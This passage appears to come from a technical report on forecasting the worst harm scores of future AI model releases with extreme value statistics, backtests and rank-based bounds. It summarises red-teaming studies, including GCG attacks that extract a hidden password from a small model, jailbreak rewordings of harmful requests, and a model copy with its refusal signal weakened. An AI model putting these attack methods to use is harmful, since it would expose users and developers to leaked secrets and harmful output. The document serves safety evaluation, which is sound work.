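The noise would be there even if the tail were exactly exponential, with scale σ. Fitting a line to the ten highest of M scores and extending it to 10M prompts gives a forecast that is too high by 0.79σ on average. Step 2 tends to overestimate the share of prompts above each top score on a logarithmic scale, especially the highest, so the line makes scores rise too fast. This probably explains some of the upward bias that Jones and colleagues found. Other formulas for the share can remove the average error, but not the randomness. Even a forecaster who knew the whole distribution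 couldn't predict the maximum closely, because the maximum of a large sample from an exponential tail has a standard deviation of 1.28σ.

Curvature means the true tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the line runs below the highest scores, and too high if the tail is lighter. A GEV model can follow the curve by estimating ξ, but with twelve releases the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2, so the evaluator mostly replaces curvature error with noise.

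A ceiling on the scores causes a similar error. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to Detoxify toxicity scores from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using 5,000 conversations to predict the maximum score among 50,000. On average the forecast was too high by 2.5 times the local scale of the tail, probably because the forecast line keeps rising where the scores flatten out near their limit.

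The direction of the error can also change with the number of test prompts. For another score, the log-probability that a response begins with an offensive word, the average forecast was 2.5 scale units too low with 1,000 test prompts and 0.35 too high with 5,000. In both cases the deployment had ten times as many prompts as the test. Subtracting the bias measured at one sample size from forecasts at the other would have made them worse on average.

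### When the test set lacks a rare kind of input

The third source of error matters most for releases. Suppose a share ε of all inputs belongs to a rare, dangerous kind. The chance that a test set of M inputs contains none of them while a deployment of N inputs contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to test this case. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a password and told the model never to reveal it. Most of the prompts came from ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks made with GCG. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the formula gives an 82% chance that the strong attacks are absent from the test and present in deployment. When that happens, the line describes only the template prompts, and the worst deployment prompt is far above it.

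A generalised Pareto fit can correct for curvature, but this doesn't help because the fit contains no more information about the missing attacks than a straight line does. Correcting the forecast by its average past error doesn't help much either. The forecast depends only on the ordinary prompts, so it is about the same whether or not a strong attack will appear in deployment.

The forecasts also failed on prompts that nobody had designed to break them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with a median of 28 across the models.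 Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

These factors overstate the usual error, because they come from the least favourable deployment size for each model and from only 44 test prompts. The experiment also doesn't separate the error due to missing kinds of prompt from the error due to curvature. Still, the forecast erred in the dangerous direction for every model, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection.

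Forecasts can also miss a release unlike its predecessors. Suppose one release in 20 is dangerous, for instance because the developer has replaced its safeguards with an untested design. The chance that the first twelve releases include no dangerous ones and the next ten include at least one is 0.95^12 × (1 − 0.95^10), or 22%. The evaluator can't rule this out from the data, because twelve releases without a dangerous one are consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as 22% per release. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten is 92%.

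If anything, the comparison with prompts is too favorable, because the rate may not be stable. If the new safeguards did not exist until the thirteenth release, the chance of seeing them in the first twelve was zero. Schwarzer and Niekum cover this case by using separate values of ε for the test and the deployment. When the test value is zero, no test set can contain the dangerous kind. They conclude that an unlucky sample and a change of distribution are two ends of one continuum.

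They also prove that two score distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have an arbitrarily large gap between the scores that one input in N exceeds. In their proof, they add a group of very high scores to one distribution. The group's share is only 2/N, too small to affect the average, but a deployment of N inputs will probably include some of these scores. Knowing that a new release has the same mean harm score as the last one is therefore little help in predicting its maximum.

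A limit on the tail itself is more useful. If the evaluator can argue that high scores are at most ρ times as likely on the new release as on the old ones, the forecast only needs to assume ρ times as many attempts. With σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, a ρ of 3 raises the location by 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.55. The value of ρ is hard to defend because it has to hold for scores that nobody has seen yet.

### Training the model to be predictable

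Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, then measure how far the forecast line misses the highest deployment scores. Fine-tuning reduces this error mostly by lowering the scores that stick out above the line.

In the password experiment, the new method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, correcting the forecast, and the two combined each cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, in which an agent crosses a grid with rare traps, the new method cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training did about as well, cutting it by a factor of 15.

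Results on real prompts are weaker. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count their first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts as evidence, because the forecasts improved but the models stopped giving usable replies. A gentler version of the training left the replies almost unchanged and cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2.

A forecast can also be accurate when the model is unsafe. When training had no rule against raising risk scores and each split was kept fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

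Only a developer can use this method. It makes one model's worst prompt easier to predict from its other prompts, but it doesn't make the next model resemble this one. If a developer adopted it at the thirteenth release, that release would probably be safer, but its maximum would no longer come from the same distribution as the first twelve.

### Estimating the risk of each prompt

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in for harm. Angell and colleagues, in April 2026, estimated the probability of any harmful response to a given prompt. They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. They then sample responses from this version and correct for the change:

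estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds response x harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the response's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the sampling model. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. 500 samples from the original have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response. The same number from the unsafe version contain about 250 harmful responses, and each counts for about 0.0002, so the average comes out near the true 0.0001. In tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights.

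Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Small changes in wording made a large difference to the risk of a harmful answer. One request had an estimated 0.02% chance of getting one from Qwen2.5-7B, but its most dangerous rewording had a 45% chance.

They split the resulting 7,725 prompts at random, using 30% to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. They calculated the chance that at least one of n new prompts would exceed a risk of τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the observed share of test prompts with a risk of τ or less. This method did not involve fitting an extreme value distribution. The forecasts closely followed the actual chances at a range of thresholds.

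However, this test was easy. With 25 rewordings per request and a random split, every one of the 309 requests almost certainly appeared on both sides, so the forecast was tested only on new wordings of familiar requests. A stricter test would keep all rewordings of a request on the same side. The equivalent for releases is to hold out whole releases. If an evaluator instead pooled the attempts on all twelve releases and split them at random, a good match would show only that half the attempts predict the other half.

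The method also can't forecast scores above the highest test score, because F(τ) is 1 for any τ above it. Yet under a 30/70 split, there is a 70% chance that the riskiest prompt is in the deployment set. The evaluator with twelve releases therefore still needs a model of the tail, with all the errors described above.

### A search that learns

In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) studied software testing rather than language models, but their work is relevant because it compares forecasts with later attempts by a search that improves as it goes. The search looks for pairs of inputs on which a program does very different amounts of work, since such differences can leak secrets. On one password checker, they fitted an extreme value model to the first 3,226 attempts, in which the largest difference was 69, and then let the search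 run for another 20,000 attempts.

| Further attempts | Forecast and 95% interval | Actual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 (36 to 50) | 84 |
| 2,000 | 50 (39 to 62) | 84 |
| 5,000 | 59 (42 to 76) | 96 |
| 10,000 | 66 (45 to 88) | 96 |
| 20,000 | 73 (48 to 99) | 96 |

Baez and colleagues report an error of only 0.03% for the last row, but they seem to have compared the actual maximum with the upper end of the interval and written 0.03 as a percentage when it means 3%. The central forecast was 24% too low. The other four intervals did not contain the actual maxima, though these failures aren't independent because the rows overlap.

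The intervals are part of the problem because they account for uncertainty about a return level but not for the random variation of the maximum around it. The search also uses its best results to guide later attempts, as automated red teaming does within a release, so those attempts tend to be more extreme. Developers also learn from past results between releases, but they usually try to lower the scores.

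### Backtesting a model of releases

None of these studies tells an evaluator how well a GEV model would forecast the next release. The direct way to find out is a backtest, which makes forecasts for past releases using only earlier ones:

1. Fix the harm score, the transform, the prior and the software before looking at how well any forecast does.
2. Fit the model to the first eight maxima, and save the full predictive distribution for the ninth.
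3. Note the percentile of that distribution at which the ninth maximum actually falls.
4. Add the ninth maximum, fit the model again and forecast the tenth. Continue to the end of the series.

Twelve releases give four forecasts. If the model is right, the percentiles at which the observed maxima fall in their forecast distributions should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Under the posterior from the earlier worked example, with μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and three possible values of ξ, a maximum of 2.4 would be at the 94th percentile. Four such results in a row would mean that the forecasts are too low, though a single one would be unremarkable.

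If a decision depends on a threshold, the evaluator should also score the forecast probability p of exceeding it. The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The usual logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln p if the release exceeds the threshold and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The penalty is infinite if the forecast gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred. This can easily happen with a fitted GEV distribution that has a negative ξ.

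Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a rule that avoids this. For a true probability q and a forecast p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

where a small positive ε keeps the penalty finite at p = 0, and an α above about 1.5 penalises underestimates more than overestimates. They use it where q is known. An evaluator who knows only what happened can replace q with 1 if the release exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, and the rule is still proper. With α = 2 and ε = 0.001, the penalties are

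| Forecast chance | Log penalty, not exceeded | Log penalty, exceeded | New penalty, not exceeded | New penalty, exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 993 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 85 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 |

The evaluator should choose α and ε before the backtest, because these choices can affect which model scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating rare outputs in very small language models. One method tended to do better when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but another that tended to overestimate could do better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more.

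### How many releases a backtest needs

Four forecasts are enough to detect only very large errors. If the model is right, a new release should exceed the predicted 20-release level 5% of the time, and the chance of two or more exceedances in four forecasts is 1.4%. Two exceedances would therefore be strong evidence against the model. But if the true rate is 10%, twice what it should be, the chance of two or more is still only 5%.

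The next table shows how many forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an error, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The figures use a normal approximation and are slightly too low.

| Predicted level | Stated chance of exceeding it | Actual chance | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 75% | 23 |
| 10-release level | 10% | 20% | 69 |
| 20-release level | 5% | 10% | 149 |
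| 100-release level | 1% | 2% | 793 |

With a release every two months, 69 forecasts would take more than eleven years and 793 would take 132. The evaluator therefore has to use the simulations described earlier to check the higher levels.

A backtest is much better at detecting forecasts that are centred in the wrong place. If the evaluator converts the percentiles to normal scores and averages them, detecting an error of δ standard deviations takes about 6.2/δ² forecasts, which is seven for an error of one standard deviation and 25 for half of one. In the earlier example of drift, the location rose by 0.1 per release. A model without a trend would forecast about 0.45 too low for the ninth release and 0.6 too low for the twelfth, and the gap would keep growing. Seven or eight forecasts would probably be enough to detect this error.

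Forecasts for several releases at once are harder to check. A forecast made after twelve releases of the highest score among the next ten can't be checked until the 22nd release, and forecasts made in between cover mostly the same releases. Pooling results from several developers would provide more forecasts, but here too, correlation between releases means they count as fewer independent ones.

A good backtest result can also be misleading if all the past releases were of the same kind. The evaluator should score forecasts for the first release on each new base model separately from forecasts for later releases on that model, because the first releases are the most likely to differ from their predecessors. If twelve releases use four base models in turn, with three releases on each, the base model changes at the fourth, seventh and tenth releases. A backtest that starts by fitting the first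 eight releases can test forecasts on only one of these changes, at the tenth release.

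## Methods that use more data or assume less

An evaluator who made 10,000 attempts on each of twelve releases has 120,000 scores, but a GEV fit to the maxima uses only twelve of them. Using the rest can make the tail index ξ much easier to estimate, although the evaluator still has data on only twelve releases. The evaluator could also avoid estimating ξ, or wait for the new release and test it directly.

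### The r largest scores

The smallest change is to keep the r highest scores from each release, x₁ > x₂ > … > x_r, instead of only the highest. Let z_j = 1 + ξ(x_j − μ)/σ. If r is much smaller than the number of attempts, the joint density of these scores is approximately

σ^(−r) × exp{ −z_r^(−1/ξ) } × Π z_j^(−(1 + 1/ξ))

where Π multiplies over the r scores. The exponential contains only the lowest of them because it represents the chance that no other attempt scored above x_r. With r = 1 this is the GEV density, and μ, σ and ξ mean the same for any r. The evaluator can therefore multiply the densities for the twelve releases and sample from the posterior as before.

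The gain in precision is large. The table shows the standard error of ξ for twelve releases when ξ = 0, calculated from the Fisher information.

| Scores kept per release | Standard error of ξ | Releases needed for the same precision from maxima alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 67 |

Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach*, found similar gains in real data. For 141 years of rainfall in Atlantic City, using the eight wettest days of each year cut the standard error of ξ from 0.071 to 0.032. For sea levels at Lowestoft in England, using the 33 highest values of each year narrowed the 95% interval for the 100-year level from 2.06 to 0.43, almost entirely by lowering its upper end.

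A larger r reduces noise but adds bias, because lower scores follow the limiting distribution less closely. Bader and colleagues choose r by testing the fit at r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. One test checks whether adding the rth score changes the log-likelihood by about as much as the model predicts. It needs around 50 blocks, and a slower test based on simulation worked with 25. They did not try either test on as few as 12 blocks, so an evaluator should probably keep r small and check that the answer doesn't change much between, say, r = 3 and r = 10.

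The top scores also have to be separate events. At Lowestoft, Bader and colleagues took the highest reading of the year, deleted the readings around it, and repeated, so that each storm counted only once. A red-teamer's ten highest scores may be ten rewordings of one jailbreak, in which case only the highest should count.

These standard errors assume that every release has the same μ, σ and ξ. If one release has weak safeguards, all ten of its top scores will be high, and a model with a shared μ will treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The extra scores then narrow the posterior without making it more accurate.

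### Peaks over threshold for each release

The solution is to give each release its own location, which the evaluator can estimate if they have many scores per release. Peaks over threshold, the method Zhou used, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over a high threshold u:

P(score > u + x, given score > u) = (1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a release has Λ scores above u on average. The number above u + x is then roughly a Poisson variable with mean Λ(1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ), and the maximum stays at or below u + x only if that number is zero. So

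P(M ≤ u + x) = exp{ −Λ(1 + ξx/σ_u)^(−1/ξ) }

This is a GEV distribution with the same ξ. The link between the scales, which Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, derive from a Poisson process, is

σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ)

Solving for the GEV parameters gives

σ = σ_u Λ^ξ

μ = u + σ_u(Λ^ξ − 1)/ξ, or u + σ_u ln Λ when ξ = 0

The maximum therefore depends on two things that the evaluator can now measure separately: how often a release passes the threshold and how far it goes past. Take two releases with 10,000 attempts each and a threshold of −1 on the logit scale. The first has 40 scores above it and the second has 200, and in both cases ξ = 0 and the mean excess is 0.5. Their locations are

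−1 + 0.5 × ln 40 = 0.84

−1 + 0.5 × ln 200 = 1.65

One maximum per release is too little data to detect this difference of 0.80, because the maxima of two identical releases would differ by a similar amount by chance (the standard deviation of the difference is 0.91). Estimating the difference from the counts gives a standard error of about 0.09.

The fit within each release describes how scores vary between attempts, and the spread of the twelve locations describes how releases vary. A GEV fit to twelve maxima combines both kinds of variation in the same σ and ξ, which is why the earlier mixture of strong and weak releases appeared to have a heavy tail.

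### Pooling ξ across releases

An estimate of ξ from a single release with 50 scores above the threshold has a standard error of about 0.14. If all twelve releases share one ξ, pooling them reduces the standard error to 0.04, even when each has its own location and scale. Hydrologists have made this assumption since at least 1975, when the British Flood Studies Report used one generalised Pareto shape for all sites in a region, according to *Bayesian spatial clustering of extremal behaviour for hydrological variables* (2019). In *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017), sharing information between neighbouring places barely changed the estimated scales but made the estimates of ξ much smoother. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* also uses a common ξ, on the grounds that the prior would almost entirely determine a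 separate ξ for each maximum.

Sharing ξ can introduce its own bias. *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso* (2026) points out that the generalised Pareto likelihood falls faster when ξ is too low than when it is too high, so a pooled estimate tends towards the heavier tails in the group. For a safety forecast, overestimating the tail is better than underestimating it. An evaluator who doubts that all releases share one ξ can give each release its own ξ, drawn from a common distribution, and check how much the values vary.

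A prior is easier to choose for a generalised Pareto model than for a GEV model. Northrop and Attalides report that the Jeffreys prior never gives a proper posterior for the GEV model, but gives one for the generalised Pareto model with a single excess over the threshold, and that a uniform prior does so with at least three.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of doing so and found none entirely satisfactory, partly because most distributions change gradually and have no correct threshold. They applied 14 methods based on the generalised Pareto distribution to summer rainfall in Padua. The chosen thresholds ranged from 13.6 mm (663 days above it) to 53.1 mm (34 days). Estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimated 100-year levels differed much less, from 108 to 125 mm. An evaluator should repeat the forecast at several thresholds and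 report the range.

Belzile and Davison suggest having at least 20 scores above the threshold. A threshold that suits a weakly defended release may leave a well-defended one with fewer than 20, so it may be simpler to keep the same number of top scores from each release. The r-largest density then applies, with a separate μ for each release.

### What the extra scores can't do

To forecast a thirteenth release, the evaluator still has to estimate the distribution of locations from only twelve of them. Suppose σ = 0.5, ξ = 0, and the twelve locations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the evaluator knew all twelve exactly, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.35 to 0.85, assuming that locations are independent and normally distributed. The chance that the next release exceeds 3.5 is 0.9% at the lower end of that interval and 2.5% at the upper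 end. More attempts on the old releases would not narrow that range. If locations follow a trend or depend on the developer, the model has to include that.

Block maxima also have an advantage when attempts come in clusters. If the 200 high scores in the example were 40 ideas with five near-identical rewordings each, the release would behave as if it had 40 independent high scores. Its location would be 0.84, the same as the other release's, and the apparent difference between them would come entirely from counting the rewordings as independent. Block maxima already reflect clustering, so Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, recommend them for return levels of clustered data. They recommend peaks over threshold for the chance that a single observation exceeds some level. With independent data, they found that neither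 method was better in general. When both methods converge at the same rate, block maxima usually have less variance and more bias.

An evaluator could go further and model every score. Zorzetto, Canale and Marani (2020), in *Bayesian non-asymptotic extreme value models for environmental data*, gave each year of rainfall its own distribution F(x; θ), let θ vary between years, and calculated the distribution of the yearly maximum by averaging F(x; θ)^n over θ, where n is the number of rainy days in the year. They trained this full model, along with a GEV model and a threshold model, on simulated series of 20 and 50 years, then tested all three on 500 new years. With 50 years of training data, the full model forecast new maxima best in three of four scenarios and had the narrowest intervals in all four. The threshold model beat the GEV model except when the rainfall distribution varied between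 years, the case most like changing AI releases.

Zorzetto and colleagues had a physical argument for the shape of the rainfall distribution, but no similar argument exists for harm scores. Most of the scores would also come from refusals, so a model fitted to all of them would mainly describe refusals and could be badly wrong about the few high-scoring responses.

### A forecast from ranks alone

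All these methods assume a shape for the tail. The symmetry argument that gave a 45% chance of a new record in the next ten releases assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally probable.

With k past releases, N future ones and no ties, the highest of all k + N scores is equally likely to belong to any release, so the chance that it belongs to a future one is

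N/(N + k)

With twelve past releases, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/13, or 7.7%. By the same reasoning, the chance that none of the next ten beats the old record is 55%, that exactly one does is 26%, that two do is 12%, and that three or more do is 8%.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) turns this result into a prediction bound that is valid for any distribution. The highest past score is a 95% bound on the next release's score only if 1/(k + 1) is at most 5%, which requires at least 19 past releases. Bounding the next ten releases together requires at least 190. With only twelve, even the highest past score is too low, so the only 95% bound that holds for every distribution is infinity.

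Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than iid. Releases that share an unknown ξ are dependent but still exchangeable, and releases in which weak safeguards turn up at random are also exchangeable. Ties do little harm, since they can only lower the chance of strictly beating the record. Drift is much worse, as is dependence that links some releases more closely than others. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists both as ways exchangeability can fail. The table shows the effect of drift when maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with σ = 0.5.

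| Change in location per release | Chance that the 13th release sets a record | Chance that any of the next ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| None | 7.7% | 45% |
| Rises by 0.1 | 20% | 88% |

The rank rule is a useful check on a GEV forecast, but the two needn't agree for any one series. The 7.7% is an average over all possible sets of twelve scores, and the true chance is lower if the old record is unusually high. If p is the true chance that a new release beats the record, then p is below a value q only if at least one of the twelve scored in the top q of the distribution, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^12. In 90% of series, p is therefore between 0.4% and 22%.

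In the worked GEV forecast, the next release had a 1.2% chance of exceeding 3.5. If 3.5 were the highest score so far, that forecast would be unremarkable, because a true chance of 1.2% or less occurs in about one series in seven. A forecast of 0.01% would be suspicious, because a chance that low occurs in about one series in 800. A fitted GEV distribution with a negative ξ can easily produce such a forecast if its upper endpoint is just above the old record. In simulations with thirteen identical releases, the forecast chance of a record should average 7.7%, and a lower average means the method underestimates that chance.

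To estimate how far a new release might exceed the old record, the evaluator still needs a tail model. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, forecast the size of future peaks using the fact that a generalised Pareto tail keeps its shape when the threshold rises. Above a high score v, the mean excess is roughly

[σ + ξ(v − μ)]/(1 − ξ)

Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the old record is 2.4. A release that beats the record does so by an average of 0.18 if ξ = −0.2, 0.50 if ξ = 0 and 0.98 if ξ = 0.2. The rank rule gives a 7.7% chance of a new record in all three cases.

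*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines rank-based conformal prediction with extreme value theory. It fits a generalised Pareto tail to set bounds at confidence levels too high for the ranks of the available data. In simulations and in forecasts of river flow, its intervals covered new extremes better than the standard rank-based ones, but the method loses their coverage guarantee for small samples.

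### Testing the new release directly

Once the thirteenth release exists, the evaluator can measthe tail of its harm scores directly, without assuming that it resembles the first twelve. This takes a lot of testing, because a behaviour that one prompt in 3,000 triggers will often be absent from a test of 3,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues reduced the testing needed for one prompt at a time, but their method requires the model's weights. RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, works across prompts and requires only the model's responses.

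RareTrap starts by defining a distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, to convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). It then climbs towards the target score through a series of nested thresholds:

1. Score 200 random prompts. If at least 20 reach the target, report their share and stop.
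2. Otherwise, score 800 more and set the first threshold at the level that the top 10% reach.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping only changes whose responses stay above the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Set a new threshold at the top 10% of these, and repeat until at least 10% reach the target.
5. Multiply the share that reaches the target by 0.1 for each threshold passed on the way.

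For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such response on average, with a 29% chance of producing none.

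Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for excessive length and repetitive output, and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for length alone. Some estimates needed only 200 evaluations because at least 10% of random prompts triggered the behaviour, so plain sampling was enough. Runs that used the nested thresholds took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The table gives some of the results for responses of at least 20,000 tokens.

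| Model | Surrogate | Evaluations | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 200 | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Itself | 200 | 54.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2,800 | 0.93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,900 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 3,700 | 0.034% |

Changing the surrogate changed the result for Nemotron Nano by a factor of almost 60. Each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that none of the probabilities estimate how often users will see the behaviour. A series of releases would need the same surrogate for every release, for the same reason it needs the same judge.

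In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the sampling method's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for probabilities much smaller than those they could check this way.

They also did not test harmful answers, which would probably be harder. Length rises gradually, so the search can nearly always find a slightly longer response. But a harm judge may give every refusal a zero, and if more than 90% of random prompts lead to refusals, the first threshold is zero and the search has nothing to guide it. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias their estimates even for length. A graded score that separates firm refusals from hesitant ones would help. So would a prompt distribution closer to real requests, since random strings of tokens are unlikely to resemble a jailbreak.

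If those problems can be solved, the result converts directly into a forecast for the release. If each prompt has a 0.034% chance of triggering the behaviour, 10,000 independent prompts from the same distribution have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. The forecast covers only the release tested, so a developer planning ten releases can forecast the first when it is ready but must wait to test the other nine.

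## What a release decision can take from the forecast

Suppose the evaluator tells the developer that the 100-release level is 3.30 on the logit scale, or 0.964 on the original scale, as in the earlier worked posterior. Some releases should score above this level, though a manager could easily mistake it for a maximum. Even if the fitted model is exactly right, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of the next ten releases will exceed it. The level itself is also uncertain. It is 2.50, 3.30 or 4.77 on the logit scale, depending on which of the example's three tail indices is used.

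A return level also stops applying when the conditions behind the data change. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021) argues that an n-year return level loses its physical meaning when the chance of exceeding a given wind speed changes from year to year. It instead uses the level for which the expected number of exceedances over the coming n years is one. This definition can handle a known trend, but the level is still not an upper bound. In the earlier example, where the location rises by 0.1 per release, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the next ten releases exceeds such a level.

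### Three ways to word the forecast

Three of the four outputs described earlier are likely to appear in a release decision: a return level, an upper credible limit on that level, and the probability of passing a threshold. The posterior from the worked example gives a figure for each.

The evaluator could report the plug-in return level as follows: "If future releases vary as the first twelve did, and our fitted tail is exactly right, each release has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.964 on its highest-scoring test." The fitted tail is almost certainly not exactly right, so the evaluator should not report this figure alone.

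The upper credible limit supports the statement "Under our model and prior, there is at least a 95% probability that the true 100-release level is no higher than 0.992." This limit is 4.77 on the logit scale, the highest of the three possible levels. The 95% describes confidence in the level, but readers could easily take it as a promise that 95% of releases, or all of them, will stay below 0.992. Under the full posterior, there is a 3% chance that at least one of the next ten releases exceeds 0.992, and a 21% chance that at least one of the next 100 does.

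The predictive probability can be reported as "Under our model and prior, and if the next ten releases vary as the first twelve did, there is an 11% chance that at least one has a highest test score above 0.97." Of the three, this is the most useful for a developer planning ten releases, because it covers all ten and already includes uncertainty about the tail.

But the 11% is an average of chances of 0, 6.5% and 26.8% under the three tail indices, so it can hide their disagreement. A developer may therefore want a limit on the probability as well. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of such a rule for a customer-support chatbot. The company accepts a version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of a serious failure in one billing conversation is below 2.5%. The rule also specifies which customers it covers, how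 long it remains valid and how much the system may change.

If a developer set the same 2.5% limit on the chance that the next release's worst harm score exceeds 0.97, the forecast's average of 1.2% would meet it, but its 95% upper credible limit of 3.1% would not. The developer has to choose which of the two figures to compare with the limit before seeing the results.

Zhao's rule is practical because conversations are plentiful. If they are independent and the judge is accurate, 119 conversations without a serious failure are enough to meet the rule. Applying the same reasoning to releases would require 119 releases without an exceedance.

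### From a test score to harm

A harm score describes one response, but the harm from a release depends on how many people try to misuse the model and what they manage to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of gaps in current practice, warns that evaluation results alone cannot express risk.

The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. The forecast chance that the release gives at least one response above 0.97 is 1.2% in the evaluator's own test, but it rises to 48% if users make 100 times as many attempts of the same kind.

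Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the harm from misuse as

expected annual harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the average damage when it does. They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. They then multiply by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access and possibly above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download.

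In a hypothetical example, 2,000 extra attacks a year, each with a 0.5% chance of causing $4 million of damage, would cause $40 million of expected harm a year. Access controls that prevented 90% of these attacks would cut this to $4 million, even if the model's maximum harm score stayed the same.

The maximum score is not a term in this formula. It might be evidence about P, but an attack usually has several stages, and P is the product of their chances of success. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. If a model raised the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, P would only double, and it would remain tiny if the laboratory stages nearly always failed. Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to estimate expected casualties.

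One illustrative estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of this comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. These attacks don't need a response with a record harm score, so a forecast of the worst score could miss most of the estimated harm. The number of responses above a moderate threshold would probably be more relevant.

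The dollar figure is very uncertain. It scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage, $500 billion with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues set most other inputs by judgement and ignore how AI helps defenders. They say the model should be used to inform capability thresholds, not to decide releases.

The forecast also covers a different quantity from its legal benchmark, California's SB-53. The law concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the model gives a yearly total. Extreme value theory could suit the single-incident question, but it would need data on damage from past incidents, like the weather losses that Müller and Watson studied, instead of harm scores.

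Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for stronger safeguards based on whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, rather than on the dollar estimate. The computing budget and number of trials are fixed. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The trigger applies if the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero. They intend this to protect against a single lucky result, but the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose has a lower bound above zero after even one success. The trigger is therefore a per-release maximum of pass-or-fail scores, and more trials make it more likely to apply. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting it off in ten trials and 92% in fifty.

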